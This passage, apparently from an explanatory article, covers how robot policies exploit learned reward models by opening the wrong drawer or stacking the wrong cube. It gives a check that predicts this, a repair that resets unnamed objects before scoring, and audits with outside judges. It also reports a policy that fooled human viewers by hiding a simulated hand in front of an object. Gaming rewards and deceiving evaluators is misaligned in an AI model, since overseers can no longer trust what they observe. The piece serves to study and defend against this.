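3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

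The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the researchers' experiments. In all nine studies, it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

The most demanding tests were on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore another cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If it learned to prefer one position, it would stack whichever cube was there, so stacks of the wrong cube competed with stacks of the right one. Robometer preferred stacks made from the second position. The researchers therefore predicted trouble when the second position held a near-red decoy:

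| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-cube stacks before and after training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last arrangement, the policy trained with both decoy colours and had to choose one position for both. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, so the reward favoured the target overall. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong-cube stacks in all three arrangements.

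These results also show that the check depends heavily on its last step. In the second arrangement, wrong-cube stacks scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 over all attempts. Under the drawer rule, they should have become more common, but they disappeared because stacks of the right cube scored 0.73. Developers therefore have to know which behaviours their policy can substitute for one another, and on an unfamiliar task they could easily choose the wrong comparison.

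The check also can't estimate the average score of a failure that the starting policy never produces, and an average over a handful of examples is unreliable. Evaluators have to define each type of failure in advance, because if they group attempts that scratch the cabinet with other failures, the average will hide the high scores of the scratching attempts. For language models, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies the related problem of predicting which errors in a judge a policy will exploit.

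### Putting the other objects back

When the check rejects a reward, limiting how much training changes the policy is a poor remedy. Wrong-object failures under Robometer increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a smaller change would reduce these failures but also reduce successes. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored.

After each simulated attempt, the researchers restored the simulator state saved for each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the edited frames with the original instruction. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one, the edited frames showed the upper drawer in its starting position, and the attempt lost most of its apparent progress. The average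 score of attempts that failed by moving the wrong object fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the scores of successful attempts barely fell.

Training on the edited images raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as training on the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-cube stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

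In one control, rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the fix depends on the reset. In another, a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm ruined the drawer policy. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than that, so the rule gave no reward for nearly all of them.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator whose objects can be moved after the fact and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. This is easy for "Open the middle drawer", but "Clear the table" names none of the objects that have to move, so putting them back would undo the task. If a robot knocks over a glass while fetching the red mug, the edited images would show the glass still standing, and the reward would not reflect the damage. The method also doesn't help when the robot puts the right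 mug on the wrong shelf, because the edit leaves the named object where the robot put it.

### What could replace the simulator's measurements

Luo and colleagues could see the problem because the simulator recorded how far each drawer had moved. On a task without such measurements, people could watch a sample of attempts from before and after training and record what the robot did, including which object it handled. They wouldn't need to label every training episode. Two hundred attempts from each policy would be enough to notice a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, since that difference is nearly three times its standard error.

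A policy can also fool human viewers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers responded by adding visual cues for depth.

A cheaper option is to score the trained policy with reward models that it never trained against. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, propose comparing two gains between the first and last checkpoints:

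confirmed share = gain according to the outside judges / gain according to the training reward

If the training reward's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the outside judges' average rises from 0.35 to 0.41, the share is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. This would suggest that the policy had mostly learned to score higher on its own reward model. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains alongside the share, because the share becomes unstable when the training gain is small. The share also assumes that the two scores have comparable scales, but a success probability and a five-point grade may not.

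The drawer experiment shows a more serious weakness, which is that different reward models can share a mistake. Training the policy on RoboReward-8B raised its average Robometer score by 0.057, while training it on the simulator's completion signal raised the score by 0.062. As an outside judge, Robometer would have rated the two kinds of training almost equally, although RoboReward-8B training added 11.6 points of wrong-object failures and completion-signal training added 1.6.

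Wan and colleagues also suggest giving the outside judges only the attempts that the training reward accepted and reporting how many those judges reject. This focuses the check on suspected false successes, but it still fails if every judge accepts the wrong drawer. A better panel would include a judge that works differently, such as a program that tracks each drawer's position or a person who measures the drawers with a ruler. Position sensors on a single test cabinet would catch a wrong drawer even if every reward model missed it.
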